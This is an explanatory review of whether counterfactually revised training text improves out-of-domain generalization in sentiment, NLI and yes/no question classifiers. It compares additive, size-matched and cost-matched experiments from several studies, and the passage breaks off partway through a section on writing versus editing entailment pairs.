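# Counterfactually revised training text and out-of-domain generalization: the replications that controlled for dataset size

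## Revised training text and the comparisons used to judge it

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is text for training language classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones, such as film reviews as positive or negative. In CAD, a passage appears with its original wording and label, and again after someone has edited it just enough to make a different label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to make such edits to film reviews and to pairs of sentences. Models trained on the originals and the edits together relied less on accidental features of the text.

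Researchers disagree about how much of that benefit comes from the editing itself. Adding edited examples also makes the dataset larger, and more data usually improves a classifier. Later teams compared training on edited sentence pairs with training on an equal number of ordinary ones, and found that editing gave little or no advantage and sometimes made results worse. However, the 2019 study had already matched dataset sizes for reviews and found gains.

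### Two spurious patterns

The review task is sentiment analysis, deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The reviews come from a standard dataset of 50,000 reviews from IMDb, a film website. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) recall in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that simple word-counting classifiers trained on a sample of these reviews put "horror" among their most negative words and "romance" among their most positive. Neither word expresses an opinion, but horror films had worse reviews in that sample. A program that relies on correlation cannot distinguish a word that happens to appear in negative reviews, such as "horror", from one that expresses a negative opinion, such as "awful".

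In the 2019 study, a feature is spurious, roughly, if changing it would leave the correct label unchanged. For example, replacing "horror" with "western" in a scathing review leaves the review negative, so the genre word is a spurious feature.

The other example is natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs whose premises are photo captions. Crowdworkers saw a caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence and "The pets are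 sitting on a couch" as a false one. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presented MNLI, whose 433,000 pairs were collected in much the same way but with premises from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction.

A worker asked for a false sentence about a caption can write one quickly by negating the caption, and many evidently did. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" strongly indicate contradiction. They also trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, even though the label describes a relation between two sentences.

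Negation words are a strong sign of contradiction, but they are uncommon. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that an SNLI hypothesis with a negation word is a contradiction 58.4% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, but that only 3.3% of contradictions contain such a word. Some phrases fully determine the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" appears only under the contradiction label.

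### What a revision does to the pattern

Kaushik and colleagues told their workers to flip the label, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One reviewer had complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, but kept the reference to a sports movie.

For NLI, a worker edited one sentence of the pair and left the other unchanged. One premise described a girl with "a tennis ball in her left pocket", which entails the hypothesis "A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket". The worker removed the mention of the pocket from the premise. The revised premise still described a girl with a ball, but the correct label became neutral.

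An invented example shows why this should help. Suppose 100 reviews contain "horror" and 80 of them are negative, so guessing "negative" whenever the word appears is right 80% of the time. Adding a revised version of each review, with the opposite label but still containing "horror", adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. The word now appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts the label. Words that carry the opinion remain predictive because the editors had to change them. For example, "worst" stays in the negative version and disappears from the positive one. The tennis-ball edit works the same way on hypotheses. When identical wording appears under different labels, a model can no longer tell the label from the hypothesis alone.

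However, the cancellation also affects words that can determine the label. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) give the example of a premise about two children eating pizza. An editor makes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now occurs under both labels, as "horror" did, although changing it to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. If every editor changes the verb, a model can learn to disregard numbers.

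Negation poses a different problem. Editors can reverse a review without changing the word "horror", but adding or deleting a "no" is one of the easiest ways to reverse an NLI label. In the 2019 data, the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts its premise, and a worker produced an entailment by writing "The man wears glasses". The edit is valid, but it preserves the shortcut because "no" still appears with the contradiction label. There was therefore some reason from the start to expect the method to work better on reviews than on sentence pairs.

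### The models

Most of the experiments use one of two models, BERT or RoBERTa. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT, a neural network, on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the word pieces and training it to predict them. They then fine-tuned it by training it a little further on labelled examples of each task. For RoBERTa, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated BERT's pretraining with closer attention to its settings and the amount of data. They got better scores and concluded that BERT's original training had fallen far short of what the design could do.

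Both models train on the edited examples only during fine-tuning, so the examples' effect comes on top of what the models learned in pretraining. Both models are also very old by 2026 standards, so the numbers are a limited guide to current systems.

### Additive, size-matched and cost-matched comparisons

A seed example is an original example, and a revised example is an editor's altered version of it. Unaugmented data consist of independently collected examples, with no revised examples among them. Experimenters have compared augmented and unaugmented data in three ways.

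An additive comparison sets seeds plus revisions against the seeds alone, so the augmented side is larger, sometimes much larger. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared 8,300 augmented examples with 1,700 seeds. A size-matched comparison gives both sides the same number of examples. Huang and colleagues ran this too, comparing the 8,300 augmented examples with 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. A cost-matched comparison gives both sides the same budget and lets their sizes differ. It comes from *More Bang for Your Buck*, in which Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) worked on yes/no questions about a passage. They argued that editing a question is often cheaper than writing one, and estimated $0.20 for an edited question and perhaps $0.60 for a new one.

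The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In the following example, where all figures are invented, a team has 1,000 seed examples and can buy revisions at $0.30 each or new examples at $0.60 each.

| Training set | Examples | Spent beyond the seeds | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds alone | 1,000 | $0 | 58% |
| Seeds and 500 new examples | 1,500 | $300 | 64% |
| Seeds and 1,000 revisions | 2,000 | $300 | 66% |
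| Seeds and 1,000 new examples | 2,000 | $600 | 68% |

The set with revisions scores eight points higher than its rival in the additive comparison, two points lower in the size-matched one, and two points higher in the cost-matched one. All three comparisons use the same four measurements. If the price of a revision rose to $0.60, the cost-matched rival would be the set in the last row, and the set with revisions would score lower in that comparison too.

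The additive result is the relevant one for a team working in a language with little available text, which may be unable to get the other 1,000 new examples at any price. For a team with money and plenty of text, the cost-matched result is more useful. Testing the scientific claim that a model learns something from an edited example that it does not learn from an ordinary one requires the size-matched comparison, though even that is less conclusive than it seems.

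### What equal size leaves unequal

The 8,300 augmented NLI examples come from fewer than 1,700 seeds. Each seed has four revisions, two of its premise and two of its hypothesis, so the examples form families of five that share most of their words. The 8,300 ordinary pairs have no such families. Huang and colleagues counted about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the augmented set and 60,200 in the ordinary one. Minimal edits are meant to preserve wording, so this difference is hardly a flaw in the control. But if models trained on the two equal-sized sets perform equally well, the edits could have done some good while the narrower vocabulary did some harm.

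Revised examples also take more labour than additional ordinary ones. In the pilots for the 2019 study, workers spent roughly five minutes on each revised review and four on each revised NLI sentence, at $0.65 a revision, and other workers then checked the NLI labels. The additional ordinary reviews used for comparison needed no new writing, because IMDb had thousands more labelled reviews available.

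Label balance can also affect the comparison. Adding a label-flipped revision of every example to a two-class dataset makes the classes even, whatever the original split. If 70% of the seeds were positive, the augmented set is half positive, while a random unaugmented set of the same size is still about 70% positive. The model trained on the even set may then do better on an evenly split test for reasons that have nothing to do with "horror". Experimenters can prevent this by starting with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, as Kaushik and colleagues did, or by keeping the ratio of yes to no answers the same in every training set, as Khashabi and colleagues did. The out-of-domain review sets used for testing in 2019 were not evenly split, but Kaushik and colleagues balanced them when they returned to the subject in 2020.

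### Three kinds of test

The most direct test uses revised examples held out of training. In the 2019 study, a linear classifier trained on original reviews scored 80% on original test reviews and 51%, about chance, on the revised versions. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend tests of this type for language datasets generally, with experts rather than crowdworkers making the edits. They warn that although failing such a test shows that a model has the wrong rule, passing doesn't prove it has the right one, because no set of edits covers everything that could change.

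They also advise against training on the same kind of edits that appear in the test, which is what training on CAD does. A model trained on revisions has already seen these editors' habits, and those habits are detectable. BERT, trained to tell original reviews from revised ones, was correct 77% of the time. A gain on held-out revisions is therefore weak evidence of a gain on any other text.

An out-of-domain test keeps the task and changes the source of the text. For example, a model trained on film reviews labels Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews or tweets, and a model trained on SNLI's captions labels MNLI. This test is the closest of the three to what a user of the classifier cares about, but it is a poorer guide to whether the model has stopped using a shortcut, since the shortcut can also work on the new source. Kaushik and colleagues observe that a link between genre and sentiment learned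 from book reviews might fail on kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. MNLI also has the negation pattern. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses an MNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which 1,521, under 1%, are entailments containing a negation word. If such entailments are similarly rare in the evaluation pairs, a model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will seldom mislabel an entailment as a result.

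Stress tests target one known shortcut at a time. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. The addition is always true, so the correct label stays the same, but the hypothesis now contains a "not". On the half of the set that comes from the same sources as MNLI's training pairs, the accuracy of six models fell from between 64% and 74% on the original examples to between 40% and 52%. Random guessing would score 33%.

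Nobody writes like this, so a model might do worse because the ending is strange, even if it doesn't rely on negation words. A companion test by Naik and colleagues allows a rough check. They added "and true is true", which is just as strange but contains no negation, and the same six models fell to between 47% and 58%. Each model scored 3 to 10 points lower still on the version with "not". Some of the drop therefore looks like a negation shortcut, but for five of the six models most of it appears without any negation word, and for the sixth half of it does.

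## The 2019 study: what was measured and against what

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested their review classifiers on held-out revisions and on text from other sources. These tests include a size-matched out-of-domain comparison, in which training on the augmented data gave better results. The researchers tested their sentence-pair classifiers only on SNLI and on revisions of SNLI, so the study has no out-of-domain comparison for NLI.

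### Collecting the revisions

Kaushik and colleagues hired their editors through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They accepted only US residents with at least 500 completed jobs and an approval rate above 97%. 713 people worked on the project, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

The reviews came from the training half of the IMDb dataset. The researchers dropped the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, from the remaining 20,000. Two workers revised each one. Over four weeks, the researchers read all the revisions and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no usable revision. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers randomly picked one revision to keep. They then divided the reviews into 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning the models and 488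 for testing.

Two people edited each review, and they mostly changed different words. Of the positions in a review that either editor changed, both changed about a quarter on average. The overlap was 42% in reviews of up to 50 words and 16% in the longest. There are many ways to reverse a review's sentiment. Some workers swapped adjectives, some put quotation marks around a word to suggest sarcasm, and some turned a fact into a hope, such as by changing "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic" in a description of a film's Atlantis. A revision therefore marks some of the words that carry the opinion, but probably not all of them, and the dataset keeps only one editor's revision of each review.

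For NLI the researchers sampled 2,500 SNLI pairs, with the three labels equally common. Workers rewrote the hypothesis of each pair twice, once for each label the pair did not already have. In a separate job, workers did the same to the premise. Three other workers then judged each revised pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and settled the remaining cases themselves. They kept an original pair only if all four of its revisions were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), which presents a later method for training on the same data, lists 1,666 remaining original pairs for training, 200 for tuning and 400 for testing. With four revisions each, the original training pairs yield 6,664 revised pairs, for a total of 8,330 training pairs.

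Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check, and the whole project cost $10,778. That is about $0.94 for each of the 11,504 revisions in the final datasets, including the checks and the discarded work.

### Reviews: originals and revisions

The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on the reviews. Two of them, a support vector machine (SVM) and Naive Bayes, are simple methods that here used the words in a review but ignored their order. A Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads the words in sequence, in both directions. The researchers trained the Bi-LSTM from scratch, whereas BERT was already pretrained. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of original test reviews that a model labelled correctly, and the second is the percentage of revised versions of those reviews that it labelled correctly.

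| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both together (3,414) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revisions | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

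The accuracy of the Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews fell from 79.3% on original test reviews to 55.7% on revised ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may have helped, since it included much text in which IMDb's accidental patterns did not hold.

Models trained only on revised reviews failed in the opposite direction. The SVM, for instance, scored 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. Revised reviews contain the same accidental patterns as the originals with the labels swapped, so "horror" suggests a positive review and the text is no cleaner.

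Training on the augmented set, which combines original and revised reviews, gave good results on both kinds. A set of 3,400 original reviews matches it in size. Models trained on that set did much worse on revised reviews, where the Bi-LSTM scored 59.6%, compared with 92.0% after training on the augmented set. On original reviews, the two training sets gave similar results. Scores with the augmented set were 1.4 points lower for the SVM, 1.7 lower for BERT, and 1.1 higher for the Bi-LSTM. With only 488 test reviews, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so these small differences could easily be chance.

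More original data did not close the gap on revised reviews. The Bi-LSTM still scored only 68.0% on revised reviews after training on 19,000 originals. Adding the 1,707 revisions to the training set raised that to 79.5%, and raised BERT from 88.3% to 93.9% with no loss on original reviews. The revisions enlarged the training set by less than a tenth, so size can hardly explain those gains. Genre words were among the SVM's strongest predictors after training on originals alone or revisions alone, but not after training on both.

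The researchers also tested how much a model could learn from the words that editors had left alone. They deleted from the original training reviews every passage that the editor had changed, trained models on what remained, and tested them on intact original reviews. The SVM, Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still scored between 57% and 61%, while BERT did no better than guessing. Kaushik and colleagues took this as a sign that passages that may have nothing to do with sentiment still carry substantial signal. That is plausible, but two editors of the same review mostly changed different words, so some of the signal may have come from opinions that one editor left unchanged.

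### Amazon, Twitter and Yelp

Kaushik and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in September 2019 and revised it in February 2020. The first version had no test on text from another source. The version published at ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, added such tests for sentiment, using Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

For each model, the researchers compared training on the augmented set of 3,400 originals and revisions with training on 3,400 original reviews. The augmented set gave higher accuracy for almost every combination of model and test set. BERT, for example, labelled 85.1% of the Amazon reviews correctly after training on the augmented set and 80.0% after training on originals alone. The exception was ELMo, an earlier pretrained model, which did better on Amazon with originals alone.

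This comparison was already size-matched. The augmented set was even at a disadvantage, because it contained half as many independently written reviews as the set it was compared with. Models also could not benefit from learning the editors' habits, because the editors had not revised any of the test text. In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues offered the explanation that most consumer products have no film genre, while "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same on Amazon as on IMDb. A model that relies on opinion words should therefore lose less accuracy when it moves from films to other products.

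The result is limited by its training text, which was all about films. The uneven label split in the three test sets could also have affected the scores, but it turned out not to matter much, since every model also scored higher with the augmented set on the follow-up's balanced test sets. A more practical limit is that the comparison matched the training sets by size, not cost, and a developer with access to IMDb's other labelled reviews has no reason to stop at 3,400.

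### Sentence pairs

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on combinations of seeds and revisions. They tested it on original SNLI pairs, pairs with a revised premise and pairs with a revised hypothesis. The numbers are percentages of correct labels.

| Training pairs | Original SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 seeds | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
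| 6,664 revisions | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 66.2 |
| Seeds and revisions (8,330) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

The third and fourth rows compare training sets of the same size. Training on the augmented set gave a lower score on original SNLI pairs (73.5% against 77.8%) and a higher score on revised pairs (67.1% against 55.4%). All the test pairs come from SNLI or from edits to SNLI, so these results don't measure out-of-domain generalization, which the Amazon and Yelp tests measured for reviews. Huang and colleagues tested the same training data on MNLI the following year.

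The additive comparison looks far more favourable, but about a third of the apparent benefit on revised pairs was available from ordinary data. Going from 1,666 seeds to the full augmented set raised BERT's score on revised pairs by 17.5 points without lowering its score on the originals. Going instead to 8,300 ordinary pairs raised its score by 5.8 points on revised pairs and 5.6 points on the originals.

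The augmented set also led the 8,300 ordinary pairs by much more on revised premises (20 points) than on revised hypotheses (3.5 points). When BERT was trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs, it scored higher on revised hypotheses than when it was trained on the augmented set (74.3% against 69.6%), but still about ten points lower on revised premises.

The hypothesis-only shortcut probably explains this unevenness. The researchers trained a Bi-LSTM on the hypotheses alone and tested it on original SNLI pairs. Its accuracy was 69.0% after training on 500,000 ordinary hypotheses, 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary ones, and only 44.0% after training on the augmented set of the same size. Trained on revisions alone, it scored 32.4%, slightly below the 34.7% from always choosing the most common label.

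The revisions weakened the shortcut, and dataset size does not explain the effect. However, this result follows almost directly from how the researchers built the dataset, because three of the five pairs in each family share one hypothesis with three different labels. It shows that one shortcut became harder to learn from these examples, but a model that reads both sentences could still learn a different one.

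### Why success on held-out revisions is weak evidence

The largest gains in the study are on held-out revisions, but a revised test set reverses the accidental patterns of the original data rather than just removing them. In the invented example of 100 reviews that mention "horror", a model that relies on the word classifies 80 of the originals correctly and 80 of the revisions incorrectly.

For NLI it is possible to work out the size of this effect. In the revised-premise test, each hypothesis appears twice, with the two labels that it did not have in SNLI. Suppose a hypothesis-only model labels the original pair correctly. It will give the same answer for both revised pairs, since it cannot see that the premise has changed, and will get both wrong. If it labels the original pair incorrectly, it will get exactly one of the two revised pairs right. A hypothesis-only model with accuracy *p*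 on the original pairs must therefore have this accuracy on the revised premises:

$$\frac{1-p}{2}$$

With *p* at 69.0%, the formula gives 15.5%. The Bi-LSTM trained on 500,000 hypotheses scored 15.4%, less than half what it would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

Text from a new source seldom reverses the link between "no" and contradiction, as the revised premises do. The link may be weaker or absent there, and in MNLI it runs in the same direction as in SNLI. A 20-point lead on revised premises is good evidence that the model trained on ordinary pairs relied too much on hypotheses, but it is a poor estimate of how much better the augmented model would do on a travel guide or a telephone conversation.

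The same pool of workers wrote both the training and test revisions, under the same instructions. For reviews, the researchers split the data into training and test sets after the editing, so one worker's revisions could end up in both. This matters because people who write examples for a dataset have habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports cases where models trained on examples by some crowdworkers did not generalize to examples by others.

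The word lists that Kaushik and colleagues published show some of the workers' editing habits. Workers who made a negative review positive often inserted "great", "best" and "amazing". For NLI hypotheses, "no" is among the ten words workers inserted most often when the new label was contradiction, but is not on the lists for the other two labels. A model that learned from the training revisions that "no" means contradiction would often label the held-out hypothesis revisions correctly too, so it would look more robust than it is.

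Revised reviews also seem to be easier to classify once a model has trained on some of them. An SVM trained and tested on revisions scored 91.2%, while one trained and tested on the same number of originals scored 80.0%. Perhaps editors who had to reverse a whole review in a few words expressed opinions more bluntly than the original reviewers did.

Kaushik and colleagues raised a related worry, that a model might learn to tell original reviews from revised ones and treat the two differently. It could associate "horror" with a negative label in originals and a positive one in revisions, and so do well on both test sets while still relying on the word. BERT could tell the two kinds of review apart 77% of the time, so a sentiment model could have used the difference. That does not prove that any did, and the gains on Amazon and Yelp suggest that this would not fully explain the results.

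This worry is much weaker for sentence pairs. BERT correctly identified whether a pair was original or revised 64.8% of the time in the revised-premise data and 69.7% of the time in the revised-hypothesis data. Always answering "revised" would have been right 66.7% of the time, because each original has two revisions. The case against the NLI gains therefore depends on the reversed patterns and the shared editing habits, and hardly at all on models' ability to spot an edited sentence.

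Researchers who build difficult test sets have long expected training on similar examples to raise the scores. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) describes the reasoning for NLI. If a model fails on certain examples only because its training data had none like them, a little training on examples from the difficult set should fix the failure. The improvement then shows that the model could learn to handle such examples, but not whether it has become better at anything else.

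Joshi and He later found direct evidence of this problem in the same NLI revisions. They sorted the revisions by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. The model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on held-out insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. On edits that replaced one word with another, the insertion-trained model did worse than the SNLI-trained one, scoring 67.8% against 75.2%. The full dataset mixes many types of edit, so the effect there should be milder, but a test set with the same mixture cannot reveal it.

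### The claims and how others read them

In the abstract of the September 2019 version, Kaushik and colleagues wrote that models trained on the combined data are "insensitive" to signals such as genre. In the published abstract they changed this to "less sensitive", which fits the evidence better. In both abstracts they also claimed that these models perform "just shy of those specialized to either domain". The two domains are the original and the revised examples, so the claim is about the in-house test sets, not Amazon or MNLI.

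In the conclusion of the 2019 version, they went further and wrote that their approach yields classifiers that hold up better when spurious patterns do not carry over to new data, and that it appears useful for both sentiment and NLI. They had not yet tested either task on text from a new source. The published version added three such tests for sentiment. For NLI, the evidence was still that BERT did better on revised pairs and that the hypothesis-only shortcut had become harder to learn.

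Later summaries tended not to distinguish between the tasks. Even Kaushik and colleagues, in the related-work section of their follow-up, wrote that the first study's classifiers "generalize well out of domain" without limiting the claim to sentiment, although they name the three test sets elsewhere in the paper. A reader could easily conclude that they had found the same for sentence pairs.

Critics of the method gave too little attention to the 2019 study's out-of-domain results for reviews. Huang and colleagues said that their own work differed from the first study in its focus on out-of-domain examples. This is correct for NLI, but the 2019 study did include an out-of-domain test for reviews. Joshi and He described the out-of-domain results for CAD as mixed, citing one study of NLI that found no improvement and one of question answering that found a benefit only if edits were much cheaper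 than new examples. They did not cite the size-matched gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp alongside these studies.

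## What an edit costs: reading comprehension and entailment data in 2020

Khashabi and colleagues (2020) edited yes/no questions and found that, for a fixed annotation budget, edits were more useful than new questions if each edit cost no more than about 60% as much as a new question. When the two cost the same, they were about equally useful in small training sets. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared NLI pairs that annotators produced by writing with pairs they produced by editing. Editing took just as long, and the edited data were no better for training.

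### Editing yes/no questions

The questions came from BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators found a Wikipedia passage that answered each question and marked the answer.

Khashabi and colleagues used about 4,000 of these questions as seeds and asked crowdworkers to flip the answer to each by adding or removing at most four words. For example, the answer to "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" is no, and an edited version asks whether there was a season 3. A seed and its edits form a cluster, and the median cluster has three questions.

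Unlike the 2019 editors, the workers were also supposed to keep changing a question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the right answer, though not every question reached that point. The edited questions are therefore partly selected for difficulty, and any effect of training on them could come from the difficulty as well as the editing. Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model in this way because it ties the data to that model's weaknesses.

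Three other workers then answered each edited question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". The researchers dropped questions without a consistent majority answer and those that could not be answered from the passage. In this first round, workers could see all the questions about a passage together. In a second round they saw each question alone, and the researchers again dropped those that caused disagreement. That left 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters.

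People found the edited questions no harder than the BoolQ originals, answering 89.4% correctly compared with 89.0%. The accuracy of RoBERTa trained on BoolQ fell from 86.1% on the originals to 68.7% on the edited questions. Some of that drop is expected, since the workers were trying to lower this model's confidence. But the same model scored only 71.1% on BoolQ questions that Gardner and colleagues had edited without consulting a model, so the way the edits were selected doesn't fully explain the weakness.

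For the main experiments, Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, the bigger of the two standard RoBERTa models, on samples of the edited dataset. They drew five random samples for each setting and averaged the results. They used three tests:

- 339 expert-edited questions from Gardner and colleagues, which form 70 groups
- 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset from a different domain
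- the original BoolQ test set of about 3,200 questions

### What a fixed budget buys

Khashabi and colleagues set the price of a new question at 1 unit and called the relative price of an edit the cost ratio, *r*. A cluster of *c* questions contains one new question and *c* − 1 edits, so a budget *b* buys *C* clusters according to this formula:

$$b = (1 + (c-1)r) \times C$$

Their main cost experiment used a budget of 1,500 units and clusters of up to four questions. If every cluster has exactly four questions and 0.33 is treated as one third, the budget buys the following.

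| Cost ratio | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 535 | 2,140 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |

Each row compares a clustered set of questions with a set of 1,500 unclustered ones. At a ratio of 0.33, the clustered set has twice as many questions as the unclustered set but half as many independent ones. At a ratio of 1, the two sets have the same number of questions, but the clustered set has a quarter as many independent ones.

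At a cost ratio of 0.33, Khashabi and colleagues reported gains of about 10 points on the expert edits and 5 on MultiRC. They concluded that clusters were worth buying at any ratio up to 0.6. The size of the gain at 0.6 is less clear, because the published paper's introduction gives 9 points for the expert edits and 4.5 for MultiRC, while the caption of the relevant graph gives a range of 3 to 5.

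Two further experiments help explain these gains. In the first, edits were treated as free. The researchers kept 1,000 clusters and enlarged each from one question to four, which increased the training set from 1,000 questions to 4,000. Accuracy rose steadily, as it usually does in an additive comparison. In the second, edits cost as much as new questions, and the training set stayed at 3,700 questions while the clusters grew. In this size-matched comparison, cluster size made no difference on two of the three tests.

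An edited question was roughly as useful for training as a new one, and cheap edits helped because the same money bought more of them. That is a good reason to buy edits, but it isn't evidence that editing itself helps.

The published paper is more cautious about parity than its first version, *Natural Perturbation for Robust Question Answering* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020). The first version reported that cluster size did not affect model quality, while the published paper makes an exception for a third test. The first version also reported that models trained on edited data retained their performance on BoolQ, a claim the published paper qualifies with "for the most part". The exception may therefore be the original BoolQ test.

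The source of the single questions is also unclear. The equal-price experiment needed 3,700, but the edited dataset's training set has only 2,408 clusters, so one question per cluster would not have been enough. Khashabi and colleagues also don't specify whether the question drawn from a cluster was always the original. If some were edits, the comparison was partly between two sets of edited questions, which would make parity more likely.

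### The full training sets

An appendix to the BoolQ study contains a less favourable comparison. Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the original BoolQ training questions, on all the edited clusters (a set of nearly the same size), and on both. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training set | Questions | BoolQ test | MultiRC | Expert edits | Crowd edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
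| Original BoolQ | about 9,400 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| Edited clusters | 9,727 | 78.6 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.4 |
| Both | up to 19,100 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 81.1 |
| Always the most common answer | none | 62.2 | 63.4 | 50.7 | 53.2 |

The model trained on edited clusters did better only on the crowd edits, which came from the same editing project as its training data. It did worse on MultiRC and no better on the expert edits, the test where training on edits would be most likely to help.

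However, 260 questions are too few to settle the MultiRC comparison. The standard error of a score of 76.5% is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.765 \times 0.235}{260}} \approx 0.026$$

That gives a 95% margin of about 5 points either way, and the margin for 70.3% is slightly larger. The 6.2-point gap is 16 questions. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin on the gap would be about 7.6 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

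Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The gap would pass the conventional significance test if there were fewer than about 65 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Khashabi and colleagues did not publish the number of such questions.

The favourable MultiRC result has the same problem, since a gain of 4.5 or 5 points is 12 or 13 questions. Averaging over five training samples reduces the noise from the choice of training data, but every model was tested on the same 260 questions. MultiRC is the only one of the three tests with questions from another domain, so the study is weak evidence about out-of-domain generalization in either direction.

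On the expert edits, the 1.8-point deficit is only six questions and could easily be chance. The 9- or 10-point gain at low cost ratios is more than 30 questions and is harder to attribute to chance. But the 339 questions come from only 70 groups, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions in a group wrong, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the usual formula gives.

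The 7.5-point loss on the BoolQ test is too large to be chance, since the test has about 3,200 questions and the margin of error on the gap is about 2 points. The loss is probably because the test questions come from people searching for answers they did not know, while the edits come from workers who had the passage and the answer in front of them. Clark and colleagues had used search queries because questions written to order tend to need only surface-level reasoning. The edited training set has at most about 2,400 search queries, compared with 9,400 in the original.

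Edited data kept pace at 1,500 and 3,700 questions but fell behind at 9,700, and the reason for this is less clear. Perhaps the first few edits of a question are informative and further ones add little new information. The small samples took at most four questions from each cluster. The full set has no such limit, and its clusters have a mean of 4.1 questions but a median of 3, so some must be large. Khashabi and colleagues warned that too many edits of one seed could be overly similar. Joshi and He later found that the benefit of edits levelled off as datasets grew.

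Adding the edited clusters to the original questions raised the score by 5.3 points on the expert edits and 2.3 on MultiRC, and lowered it by 0.6 on BoolQ. The combined set had up to twice as much data as the original questions alone, and the appendix has no set of 19,000 ordinary questions to compare it with.

### Writing and editing sentence pairs

Khashabi and colleagues had to guess what a new question would cost. Bowman and colleagues measured the work of both writing new examples and editing existing ones. For both, they drew on the same pool of 19 professional annotators in the United States, with about ten on each version of the task, and took premises from Wikipedia.

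In the standard version, as for MNLI, annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, in empty text boxes. In one editing version, each box contained a copy of the premise, which the annotator changed to fit the label. In the other, the boxes contained another Wikipedia sentence similar to the premise. The researchers expected the existing text to save typing. They also hoped that three hypotheses with similar wording and different labels would leave fewer shortcuts, as in the data of Kaushik and colleagues.

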